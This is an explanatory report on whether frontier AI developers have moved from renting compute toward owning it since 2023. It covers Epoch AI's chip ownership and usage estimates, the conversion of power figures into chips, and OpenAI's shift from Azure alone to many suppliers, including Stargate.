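# The shift toward vertically integrated AI compute ownership since 2023

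## What it means to own, lease or rent AI compute

AI compute consists of the specialized chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies use to train and run AI models. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips working together. The companies that train such models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some are part of companies that own data centers. Others rent from hyperscalers, the largest data center owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle), or from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack that mainly rent out AI chips.

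Since 2023, some AI developers that rented compute have signed leases for buildings and chips that they would once have left to a cloud company. Observers sometimes call this vertical integration, meaning that one company holds successive stages of production, here chip design, data centers, cluster operation and model development. Whether the label fits depends on what each contract transfers. Several companies usually hold parts of a large data center under separate contracts, and the AI developer publicly associated with it may own none of them.

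### From the land to the training run

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, shows how different parties can hold different layers of AI compute. The lowest layer is land and electricity, which includes a site, a substation, and a grid connection or a power plant. At Abilene, a developer called Lancium provides the power infrastructure and leases the 900-acre site to the builders under a ground lease, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Commitments at this layer can be very long. Anthropic's stock-listing documents include power and data center arrangements with initial terms of 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At some planned sites, Anthropic will also pay for the fuel for gas-fired generators.

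A landlord can deliver the building as a powered shell, with its electricity and cooling supply ready but no chips inside. The Abilene buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe (a former cryptocurrency miner), the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and a small firm called Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to Financial Times reporting that Siegler quotes. A landlord can also lease directly to the AI developer. Macquarie (2026) announced a platform called Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie's funds will own the platform together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves.

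Chips, and the network that lets thousands of them work on one model, cost more than the building, land and utility works that support them. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits, uses a rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. Chips are also replaced sooner than buildings. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, so several generations of hardware will be used during a 20-year power contract.

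Someone still has to run the chips in a data center as a cluster, which means installing system software, replacing failed parts, setting up accounts, keeping customers' work separate and assigning jobs to machines. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes a program called Mission Control that handles much of this. CoreWeave and its customers both use it to set up machines, schedule work and watch performance, so they share some of the administration even in a plain rental.

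The customer's share of the work depends on the cloud software it buys. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of AI clouds, lists three CoreWeave offerings: managed Slurm, which queues jobs on research clusters; managed Kubernetes, which starts and supervises software across many machines; and "bare metal", where customers bring their own scheduler. CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes runs without a hypervisor, the layer that conventional clouds use to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. It uses separate networking processors to keep tenants apart instead.

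The top layer is the job, which is either training a model or running a finished one to answer users (inference). The developer supplies the code, data and model. Customers usually buy the layers below as a single package. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity on multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for a fixed amount whether or not they use it. It also offers on-demand machines.

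### Title, operational control and use

A company that "has" a gigawatt of compute may hold title to it, meaning it legally owns the chips or the building. It may have operational control, meaning it can decide what runs on the chips and administer the systems they run on. Or it may only use the chips, running its models on them while another company has operational control.

Developers often merely use chips, as when Microsoft, Amazon and Google host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may have no operational control over these machines and so could not switch them to research. Microsoft-hosted inference may equal up to roughly a quarter of the fleet OpenAI uses directly. Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of its OpenAI estimate but includes the equivalent in Anthropic's, because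 Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, while OpenAI did neither. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the two companies' totals slightly less comparable.

Legal ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. But it assigns ownership "informally", without strict legal tests, because outside investors hold part of some sites. They hold part of some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will hold part of Meta's planned Hyperion campus. The usual arrangement is a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which borrows money, holds the asset and leases it out. A chip counted as Meta's may therefore legally belong in part to outside investors.

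Operational control can also be split, because a building and the cluster inside it can have different operators. At one point CoreWeave leased every data center it used, and Bisnow reported that the company warned investors it did not control the operation of those buildings. The landlords ran the power and cooling for the clusters that CoreWeave operated. OpenAI's planned site in Pike County, Ohio, has the same division. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate the campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build and operate the AI facility on the campus.

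Control of rented compute also lasts only as long as the contract. Anthropic rents capacity in the Colossus data centers from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer SpaceXAI. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

### The main arrangements

The table sets out who does what under the common contracts. It gives the usual case, and individual deals depart from it.

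| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who runs the building | Who administers the cluster | Who chooses the workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Customer, within the services on offer |
| Whole cluster rented from a cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company maintains the hardware; the developer may take on much of the rest | Developer |
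| Direct lease of a building | Developer, or a company that leases chips to it | Landlord or a contractor | Developer, or a contractor working for it | Developer |
| Chips held by an SPV | The SPV | Landlord or a contractor | Developer, or a contractor working for it | Developer |
| Full ownership | Developer or its parent company | Developer or its parent company | Developer or its parent company | Developer or its parent company |

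Abilene belongs in the second row. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips, but not as the operator of the facility, and OpenAI as the user of the chips. Amazon's Indiana campus, part of Project Rainier, also belongs in that row. Amazon built it for Anthropic, which is probably its only or main user, and had filled it with about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic don't own these chips, but they have far more say over what runs on them than a customer who rents a few machines by the hour, even though people call all of these arrangements "the cloud".

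In a direct lease, a developer rents from the owner of the building or chips without a cloud service in between. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's version, called Anthropic Direct, partner companies secure the real estate and power, manage the facilities, and lease the compute to Anthropic. Such a lease is easily mistaken for ownership, and the same article describes Anthropic as essentially standing up its own data centers. Anthropic gains a larger part in decisions that a cloud company used to make, such as which chips go into which building and when. The filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, so Fluidstack's staff may still do the daily work. How freely Fluidstack could refuse an instruction depends on its contract.

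The SPV row overlaps with the direct lease. Augment, an investor site, describes a deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for an SPV that buys Google's custom AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic. An engineer at Anthropic might notice no difference from any other leased chip, but the deal differs in who holds title to the hardware and who has a claim on it if the rent stops.

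### The position in 2023

In 2023, more AI developers fit the top or bottom row of the table than do now. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's clouds, while Google and Meta ran their AI work on their own machines. In early 2024, Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that leading AI firms either managed their own data centers or had close, sometimes exclusive, partnerships with hyperscalers.

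The amounts were small by later standards. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit operations per second of one Nvidia H100 chip. CoreWeave had ten data centers in total, with about 70 megawatts, or about a third of what OpenAI was using, so a developer of OpenAI's size could hardly have met its needs from neoclouds.

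Cloud providers do not always own the chips they rent out, and an AI lab cannot always use all the chips its parent company owns. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2023, with 35% of its revenue by Lockwood's figures, and Microsoft rents some neocloud capacity on to its own customers. Some Azure customers may therefore have been using CoreWeave's chips without dealing with CoreWeave. Google's chips also serve search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* notes that a large part of them is unavailable to Google DeepMind. Meta likewise divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that rank posts and advertisements.

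### Why regulators care who runs the machines

Many proposals for enforcing AI rules rely on an operator separate from the developer. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do roughly what banks do against money laundering: identify customers, keep records, check what customers report about large training runs, and refuse service to those who break the rules. A provider is a useful check partly because it is a second company with its own billing records, whereas a developer that runs its own cluster would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and would apply the same duties to in-house compute, so that a firm could not escape them by declining to call itself a customer. That closes the legal gap but does not provide an independent check. Their paper also concentrates on companies that "own and operate data centers", and at Abilene the company that owns the chips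 does not operate the building. A rule that applies to "the operator" therefore has to specify which one, and what each operator can see or stop differs a good deal between the rows of the table.

### Gigawatts of what?

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so public figures for compute are usually given in units of electrical power. These figures mix two measures, IT power and total site power. IT power is the peak draw of the servers, the switches and the machines that manage them. Total site power, also called facility power, adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system.

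Epoch AI estimates how much power a data center needs for every watt its AI chips draw, based on Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. The complete server draws 1.53 watts for each watt the chips draw. Other IT equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and the rest of the building multiply it again by 1.4. The total is 2.44 watts, so the AI chips account for only about 41% of the power the site needs. For efficient hyperscalers like Google and Amazon, Epoch AI assumes a building factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4.

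Abilene's capacity is reported both as IT load and as total power. Each of its eight buildings supports 103 megawatts of IT load, or 824 megawatts in all. Epoch AI puts total power at 147 megawatts per building, or just under 1.2 gigawatts in all, which matches the figure in the developers' announcements. OpenAI (2026) describes the Ohio campus as "approximately 8 gigawatts-IT", while SiliconANGLE calls it a 10-gigawatt campus in its headline. The larger number matches the new generating capacity planned for the site, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

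Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a company's figure refers to IT power or site power. OpenAI put its total compute at 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without specifying which it meant. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this is IT power, partly because 1.9 gigawatts of site power would imply surprisingly few chips. If it is site power, the IT load could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. Prices per gigawatt also depend on the measure. For the same data center, the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power becomes about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

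It also helps to check whether reported power capacity is already running or only under contract. CoreWeave ended 2025 with more than 850 megawatts of active power and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, and a headline could give either figure as the company's size.

How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power supports a little under 700 H100-equivalents with Nvidia's H100 generation, about 750 with Amazon's Trainium2 and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power use grew between nine and ten times, while its computing capacity grew about 17 times.

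## How much compute frontier developers own and how much they rent

OpenAI's 17-fold growth in computing capacity came almost entirely from chips that other companies own. Determining whether frontier developers as a group have moved toward ownership requires estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. Epoch AI published its ownership estimates in April 2026 and its usage estimates in September, and both series end in December 2025.

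### Who owns the chips

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from chip sales. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered, using the earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports listed in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It then divides those chips among buyers. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, because it found no outside deliveries of these custom chips before 2026.

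Nvidia has many more customers and rarely names them, but it has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half divides between companies, and Epoch AI checks their figures against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11%, Nvidia's portion of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, during a building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13% and left Microsoft, the largest buyer, at 21%.

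Hyperscalers also pay less per chip, so their share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of its chips. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents,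 including chips it had bought but not yet switched on.

The rise in the five companies' share is better established than its level. A newsletter item from Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both figures are several points lower than those above, but the increase is nearly the same. The series can't start in 2023 because Epoch AI has TPU figures only from that year onward and found that shares based on less than a year of purchases were unstable. The rise also appears to have been slowing. For most of 2025, Nvidia's large cloud customers, a group that excludes Meta, accounted for about half of its data center revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, all five hyperscalers, including Meta, accounted for slightly more than half, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

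About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately. Epoch thinks most of it may belong to neoclouds and companies building national AI projects outside the United States. This remainder would include any AI developer that had quietly bought a modest number of chips, but it is too small for a fleet the size of OpenAI's to go unnoticed.

### How much compute the developers use

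The second dataset covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025. Hardly any disclose how many chips they run, so Epoch AI's method varies with the available evidence. For each developer, Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws every uncertain input from a range of plausible values. It reports the median result and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that some of the ranges involve guesswork.

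| Developer | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
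| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips, plus some rented compute |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company filings and data center tracking |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centers. Epoch AI's documentation gives a figure of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, which differs slightly from the figure in its launch announcement. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running in December.

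OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, but reported spending suggests an even wider gap, since Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, or about 42% of OpenAI's. Spending may understate Anthropic's capacity, because the custom chips it rents are cheaper and it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. The physical evidence favors the memo's higher figure, since Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs as well.

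Compute for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab is hard to estimate because it depends on how each parent company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business, but that half includes Gemini models sold to companies as well as chips rented to outsiders. Epoch AI's simulation puts DeepMind's share of Google's running fleet at 32% to 67%. It puts the Meta lab's share of Meta's fleet at 33% to 80%, a range that Epoch AI itself calls "vibe-sy". Because of this uncertainty, DeepMind's interval is wide, and nobody outside the companies can say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute. OpenAI may have had more, even though it owned almost no AI chips and Google owned more than any other company.

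The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those may not have been running yet. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. OpenAI then used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute, and the five developers together probably used less than half.

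The same delay distorts comparisons between owners. Epoch AI counts the hyperscalers' chips mostly from sales, but xAI's mostly from capacity already running at Colossus. This tends to make xAI look a little smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it was.

### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it reported it in gigawatts. Converting gigawatts into computing capacity requires knowing how much power each chip needs and the mix of chips in the fleet.

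An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, or about 1,450 watts with the 14% allowance for other IT equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but can do 2.53 times as many operations. A megawatt therefore supports just under 700 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,200 with GB200s. CoreWeave's filings imply nearly the same power draw for the H100. In 2024 the company added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips, nearly all of them H100s and the similar H200s, or 1,472 watts per chip.

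OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix added each year resembles what Nvidia sold outside China half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It divides the new power capacity among chip types in proportion to the total power drawn by the chips sold of each type. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to the first and 40 to the second.

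| Year-end | OpenAI's power capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

The last column rises because the fleet got newer. In 2023 it still included many A100s, the generation before the H100. The 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 brought about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,040 per megawatt. That is between the figures for the H100 and the GB200, which implies that about two-thirds of the new power went to Blackwell, the GB200's generation. Computing capacity grew 17-fold while power grew 9.5-fold, so better chips raised capacity per megawatt by a factor of about 1.8.

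These growth rates are imprecise because OpenAI seems to have rounded its power figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. A reported 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power could have grown by a factor of 7 to 13. The figure for the end of 2025 is better supported, because Epoch AI also estimated it from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year and the going price of chip rental, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, well above the 384,000 from the power-based model. With that higher starting point, OpenAI's compute would have roughly tripled in 2025 instead of more than quadrupling. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, while the spending method requires converting annual totals into a year-end rate.

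### Has ownership shifted?

Frontier developers had not moved noticeably toward owning their compute by the end of 2025. Cloud companies still owned virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began as pure renters. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab ran mainly on their parent companies' chips, as they had in 2023.

By the medians in the first table, the two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, increased their share of the five developers' combined compute from about 41% at the end of 2024 to about 48% a year later. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are uncertain enough that the true change could be zero or negative. Still, a strong move toward ownership during 2025 ought to have lowered the renters' share, not raised it.

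xAI, now SpaceXAI, was the one developer that moved from renting most of its compute to owning it. Founded in 2023, it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were running by September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the two Colossus sites supplied about 90% of its compute. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI had no large parent company, and it was the only major AI developer in that position that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI.

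That example is weaker if owning compute means holding full legal title, because outside investors partly own some of the sites, including Colossus 2, which held about half of the Colossus capacity at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which now owns the developer that had gone furthest toward owning its compute, has also begun renting part of that compute to the developer's rivals. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and possibly some of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October.

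The hyperscalers' rise from 63% to 71% does not by itself show more integration. Google and Meta both own chips and train frontier models, but they own only about half of what the five companies hold. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own the rest. Oracle mainly rents its AI chips to others, and the AI labs inside Microsoft and Amazon appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. When OpenAI rents another cluster from Oracle, the hyperscalers' share goes up, even though OpenAI owns no more than before. If OpenAI had bought those chips itself, the hyperscalers' share would have gone down.

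Google is the strongest evidence that an integrated company gained share. Its fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. Meta's fleet grew about 2.8-fold, slightly slower than the world's stock. Some of Google's new chips went to cloud customers, including Anthropic, so part of the growth in what Google owns was also growth in what another developer rents. The count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI notes that both make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

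Neither dataset shows much yet about 2026, when the split between owned and rented compute may have started to change. Epoch AI's changelog for the user estimates lists only the initial release of September 3. Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of the ownership series because the figures weren't final. It updated the underlying sales data more recently, on November 24. Its tracking of individual data centers could eventually provide an independent check on who owns what, but it covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

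Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic may own some of its new chips. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic, and in April Epoch AI expected about a gigawatt of chips to be delivered during 2026. That would be roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

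Whether Anthropic owns those chips depends on who is named as the final purchaser. In the Apollo and Blackstone deal, the SPV keeps title, but Epoch AI's informal test could reasonably credit the chips to Anthropic. The choice could move a lot of compute between the rented and owned totals. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

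## How OpenAI moved from Azure alone to many suppliers

OpenAI owned almost no AI chips at the end of 2025, just as in 2023, but it was renting from many more companies. For years its only supplier was Microsoft. The two companies have rewritten their 2019 agreement four times, and each version covered both where OpenAI could train and run its models and where customers could buy access to them. In 2025, Microsoft gave up most of its exclusive rights over where the models were trained and run, but until April 2026 it kept its main right over where customers could buy access.

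### The Microsoft agreements

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". The terms for commercializing new technology were looser, and Microsoft (2019) described itself only as the "preferred partner".

The next agreement came in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft (2023) said Azure would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". Other companies' software calls OpenAI's models through the API. Microsoft also sold access to the models through its own Azure OpenAI Service, so customers could buy from either company, but their requests ran on Azure either way.

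In June 2024 OpenAI gained capacity in Oracle's data centers, which Oracle (2024) presented as an extension of Azure. OpenAI later clarified that it was still training its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle Cloud*. The deal did not free OpenAI to choose its own suppliers.

OpenAI gained the freedom to use other suppliers in two steps. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business before taking it elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The API stayed exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could now train a model on Oracle's chips in Texas, but outside developers' API calls to that model still had to run on Azure, which kept part of OpenAI's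 inference on Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. OpenAI (2025) announced its end that October, in the same sentence as a contract to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft appears to have given up its claim on future business in return for that order. The API would remain exclusive to Azure until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. However, US national security customers could use the API on any cloud, and OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud.

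A deal with Amazon tested that boundary in February 2026. It made Amazon Web Services (AWS) the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The disagreement was presumably about whether Frontier counted as an API product.

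The April 2026 amendment made that question irrelevant. According to Microsoft, OpenAI can now serve all its products to customers on any cloud, though Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner". New products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever happens with AGI.

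| Agreement | Where OpenAI could train and run models | Where customers could get its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure | Microsoft was the "preferred partner" for sales |
| January 2023 | Azure | From OpenAI or Microsoft, both on Azure |
| January 2025 | Other suppliers if Microsoft declined the business; OpenAI could also build, mainly for research and training | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier, though the API still ran on Azure | API on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
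| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first |

Foley sees the last change mostly as Microsoft's official approval of what OpenAI was already doing. That seems right for sales. The 2025 changes mattered more for compute, because they let OpenAI sign contracts directly with Microsoft's competitors. Even so, Microsoft remained one of OpenAI's largest suppliers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders.

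### Who supplies OpenAI now

OpenAI's contracts with cloud companies and landlords differ widely in size and purpose. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle dates from September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). ConstructConnect, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's Oracle capacity at 6 gigawatts and its expanded AWS contract at $138 billion over eight years. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, according to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*. Since a deal in the summer of 2025, it has also run its services on the cloud of Google, its direct competitor.

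| Supplier | What it provides | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure cloud | $250 billion added in October 2025 |
| Oracle | Whole clusters in dedicated data centers | $300 billion contract; 6 GW |
| Amazon | AWS cloud, including Trainium chips | $138 billion over eight years; 2 GW of Trainium |
| Google | Cloud capacity for running services | No figure reported |
| CoreWeave | Rented AI chips | No figure reported here |
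| Cerebras | Chips for fast inference | $10 billion; 750 MW through 2028 |
| SB Energy | Leased data centers | About 1 GW in Texas; about 8 GW of IT load in Ohio |

OpenAI has also made agreements with chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* lists a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts, an agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts, and a preliminary agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI is designing. Adding these to the figures in the table would count some capacity twice, because some of the chips would go into data centers the table already counts. In December 2025, the Nvidia agreement was not final, and OpenAI was still getting Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

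As part of the chip agreements, suppliers also offered OpenAI shares or investment. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys the chips. Nvidia first planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as new capacity came online, but by February 2026 was reportedly moving toward a direct $30 billion investment. These terms don't establish who will own the chips, since a developer can commit to using a certain number of AMD chips while a cloud company buys them.

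### What became of Stargate

On the day Microsoft gave OpenAI permission to build, OpenAI published *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting immediately with $100 billion. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, would provide the initial equity. SoftBank would have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. If this company had bought the data centers, OpenAI would have been part owner of them. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether the company would also buy the chips.

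Abilene, which became the first Stargate site, was already under construction. Crusoe was building it for Oracle, according to Data Phoenix's *Stargate the data center project deserving of a White House event*. The finished site runs on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. OpenAI used Abilene to train GPT-5.5, its most capable model as of April 2026, but owned neither the chips nor the buildings.

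OpenAI tried to build its own data centers. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that employees scouted the country in 2025 for sites that could support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts each. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. But lenders wanted a significant premium to finance OpenAI on its own, and offered better terms if a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts at several sites, reportedly sharing the risk of cost overruns.

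In September 2025, OpenAI named five more Stargate sites. Oracle was to finance three and oversee their construction, and OpenAI planned to build the other two with SoftBank. Construction has since begun on a 1-gigawatt campus in Saline, Michigan, which OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) describes as a project with Oracle and the developer Related Digital. Oracle is also a partner in Port Washington, Wisconsin, along with Vantage Data Centers. Oracle probably owns or leases the chips at these sites, as it does at Abilene, but it isn't clear from the announcements who will hold title. Oracle was also reportedly looking for new kinds of financing with outside partners, so a special-purpose vehicle could end up holding title.

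OpenAI came closest to ownership in Milam County, Texas, where it hoped to build its first data center, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own the 1-gigawatt site. OpenAI's team traveled to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son. In January 2026 the companies compromised, and each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which would build the campus to OpenAI's design.

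OpenAI got control of how the chips are grouped and connected, and of the racks, cooling and power systems. These choices determine what kind of cluster the building can hold, and a landlord or cloud company would normally make many of them. Accounts differ on who will operate the site. The February report says SB Energy will build and operate it. Tom's Hardware's April article *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* says OpenAI will design and operate what appears to be the same site under a long lease. Both could be correct if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the cluster.

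### The turn to leasing in 2026

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had largely given up on owning data centers through Stargate. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of separate deals with Oracle and others. A person involved told the newspaper that OpenAI had "sidelined first-party data centres". OpenAI now described Stargate as an "umbrella" for its compute strategy, a definition broad enough to include data centers it rents.

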